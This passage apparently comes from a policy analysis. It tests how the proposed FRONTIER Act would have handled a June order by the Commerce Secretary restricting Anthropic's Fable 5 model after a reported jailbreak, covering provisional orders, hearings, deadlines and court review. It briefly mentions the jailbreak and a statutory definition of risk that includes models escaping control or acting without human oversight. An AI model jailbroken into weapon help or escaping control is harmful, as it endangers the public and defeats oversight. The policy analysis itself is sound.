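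Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that in October the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published her own framework for catastrophic risks, and a House Democrat proposed making it easier for injured people to sue developers. Lawsuits after an attack would compensate some victims, but developers still would not know in advance whether the government will allow a release.

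The president is another obstacle. Thune said of frontier models that "guardrails there make sense to me", but Trump saw no role for Congress (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI — Trump does not*). None of these bills had become law by early December, and any that Congress has not passed by the end of its term on January 3, 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

### The FRONTIER Act applied to the June order

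If the FRONTIER Act had been law when the White House heard about Amazon's report, and Fable 5 had been above the act's computing threshold, Lutnick would still have made the decision. He could have issued a provisional order the same day, provided he had made a preliminary determination that the model posed an "imminent catastrophic risk".

The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk must come from a model that helps with certain weapons (including cyber weapons), carries out an attack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. Lutnick would have had to connect a jailbreak that revealed minor flaws to harm on that scale. He might have argued that the same jailbreak could expose Mythos-level abilities,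 but he would have had to make that argument in writing.

Either side could use the definition to argue about Anthropic's best evidence, which is that eight other models wrote the same exploit code. Help with a weapon counts only if it is "not publicly available", so Anthropic could have cited those models. But a separate exception for public information applies only if the information is available from a source other than a foundation model, so another chatbot's answer would not qualify.

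In the order, Lutnick would have had to describe the danger with reasonable particularity, set a compliance timeline, state what would end the restriction and describe any fix that would work. He could have skipped advance notice only by explaining in writing why there was no time. The act also lets the secretary restrict particular uses or require particular safeguards, so he could have suspended Fable 5's coding functions until Anthropic installed a better filter, without mentioning anyone's nationality, and left Mythos 5 alone.

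The dates below assume that Anthropic asked for a hearing on June 13 and that Lutnick took the full 30 days to decide. Without a hearing request, a provisional order could have lasted 45 days, until July 27.

| Date | What happened | Under the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| June 12 | Anthropic receives a letter without reasons | Anthropic receives a provisional order with its basis and the conditions for ending it |
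| June 15 | Talks continue in Washington | Deadline for sending the order and its basis to Congress |
| June 26 | Lutnick reopens Mythos 5 to listed organizations | He does the same, and publishes his reasons with any redactions |
| June 30 | Lutnick withdraws the license requirement | He publishes a written decision to end the order |
| July 13 | Fable 5 has been back for 12 days | Last day for a decision after the hearing |
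| July 20 | No deadline | The provisional order lapses, a week after the decision, if it is still in force |

At the hearing, the government would have had the burden of proof and would have had to show Anthropic all the information Lutnick relied on. The act makes no exception to this disclosure requirement for classified material. If officials suspected that a Chinese group was using the jailbreak, Lutnick would have had to share the intelligence with Anthropic or leave it out of his case. Intelligence agencies would probably ask Congress to change this, for example by letting only lawyers with security clearances see the classified evidence, much as European rules do with business secrets.

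The act would have given Anthropic less help in court. Judges could not have reviewed a provisional order until Lutnick replaced it with a final one, unless the challenge claimed that the act or the secretary's authority under it was unconstitutional. A claim that this order was retaliation might therefore have had to wait for the final order. Since the restriction ended on June 30, Anthropic would probably never have reached a judge. Customers would have been no better off, because only the developer can ask for the hearing.

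A longer restriction would have exposed the government to more scrutiny. A final order lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only after making a new finding on the current facts. Lutnick would have had to publish the order, and a court could have overturned it as arbitrary. He also could not have issued a second provisional order on the same facts instead.

*Congress Moves at Tech Pace* praises these protections but finds gaps elsewhere in the act. The commerce secretary would appoint the under secretary who advises on emergencies, and the bill gives that official no budget and no power to demand documents. The emergency power has another weakness. Before a final order, the secretary must prepare a technical assessment using any relevant methods the department has published. A secretary who publishes no methods does not have to prepare an assessment, so the requirement rewards the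 secrecy that critics want to end.

The act's most ambitious clause would bar the executive branch, including the president, from using any other means to restrict a frontier model over an imminent catastrophic risk. Developers could sue over violations. The clause seems intended to prevent a repeat of June, but it applies only when the government acts because of such a risk. Lutnick's letter cited foreign military intelligence and mentioned no imminent catastrophe, so he might have sent the same letter under the new law and argued that the clause did not apply.

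Congress could close that gap by covering every restriction on a frontier model, whatever the reason. But then Commerce might need to predict a catastrophe before it could stop a developer from selling to a Russian arms maker, a sale that ordinary export controls are supposed to prevent. A better clause might leave restrictions on named customers and countries to export law, and require the emergency procedure for any order that withdraws a model from the general public.
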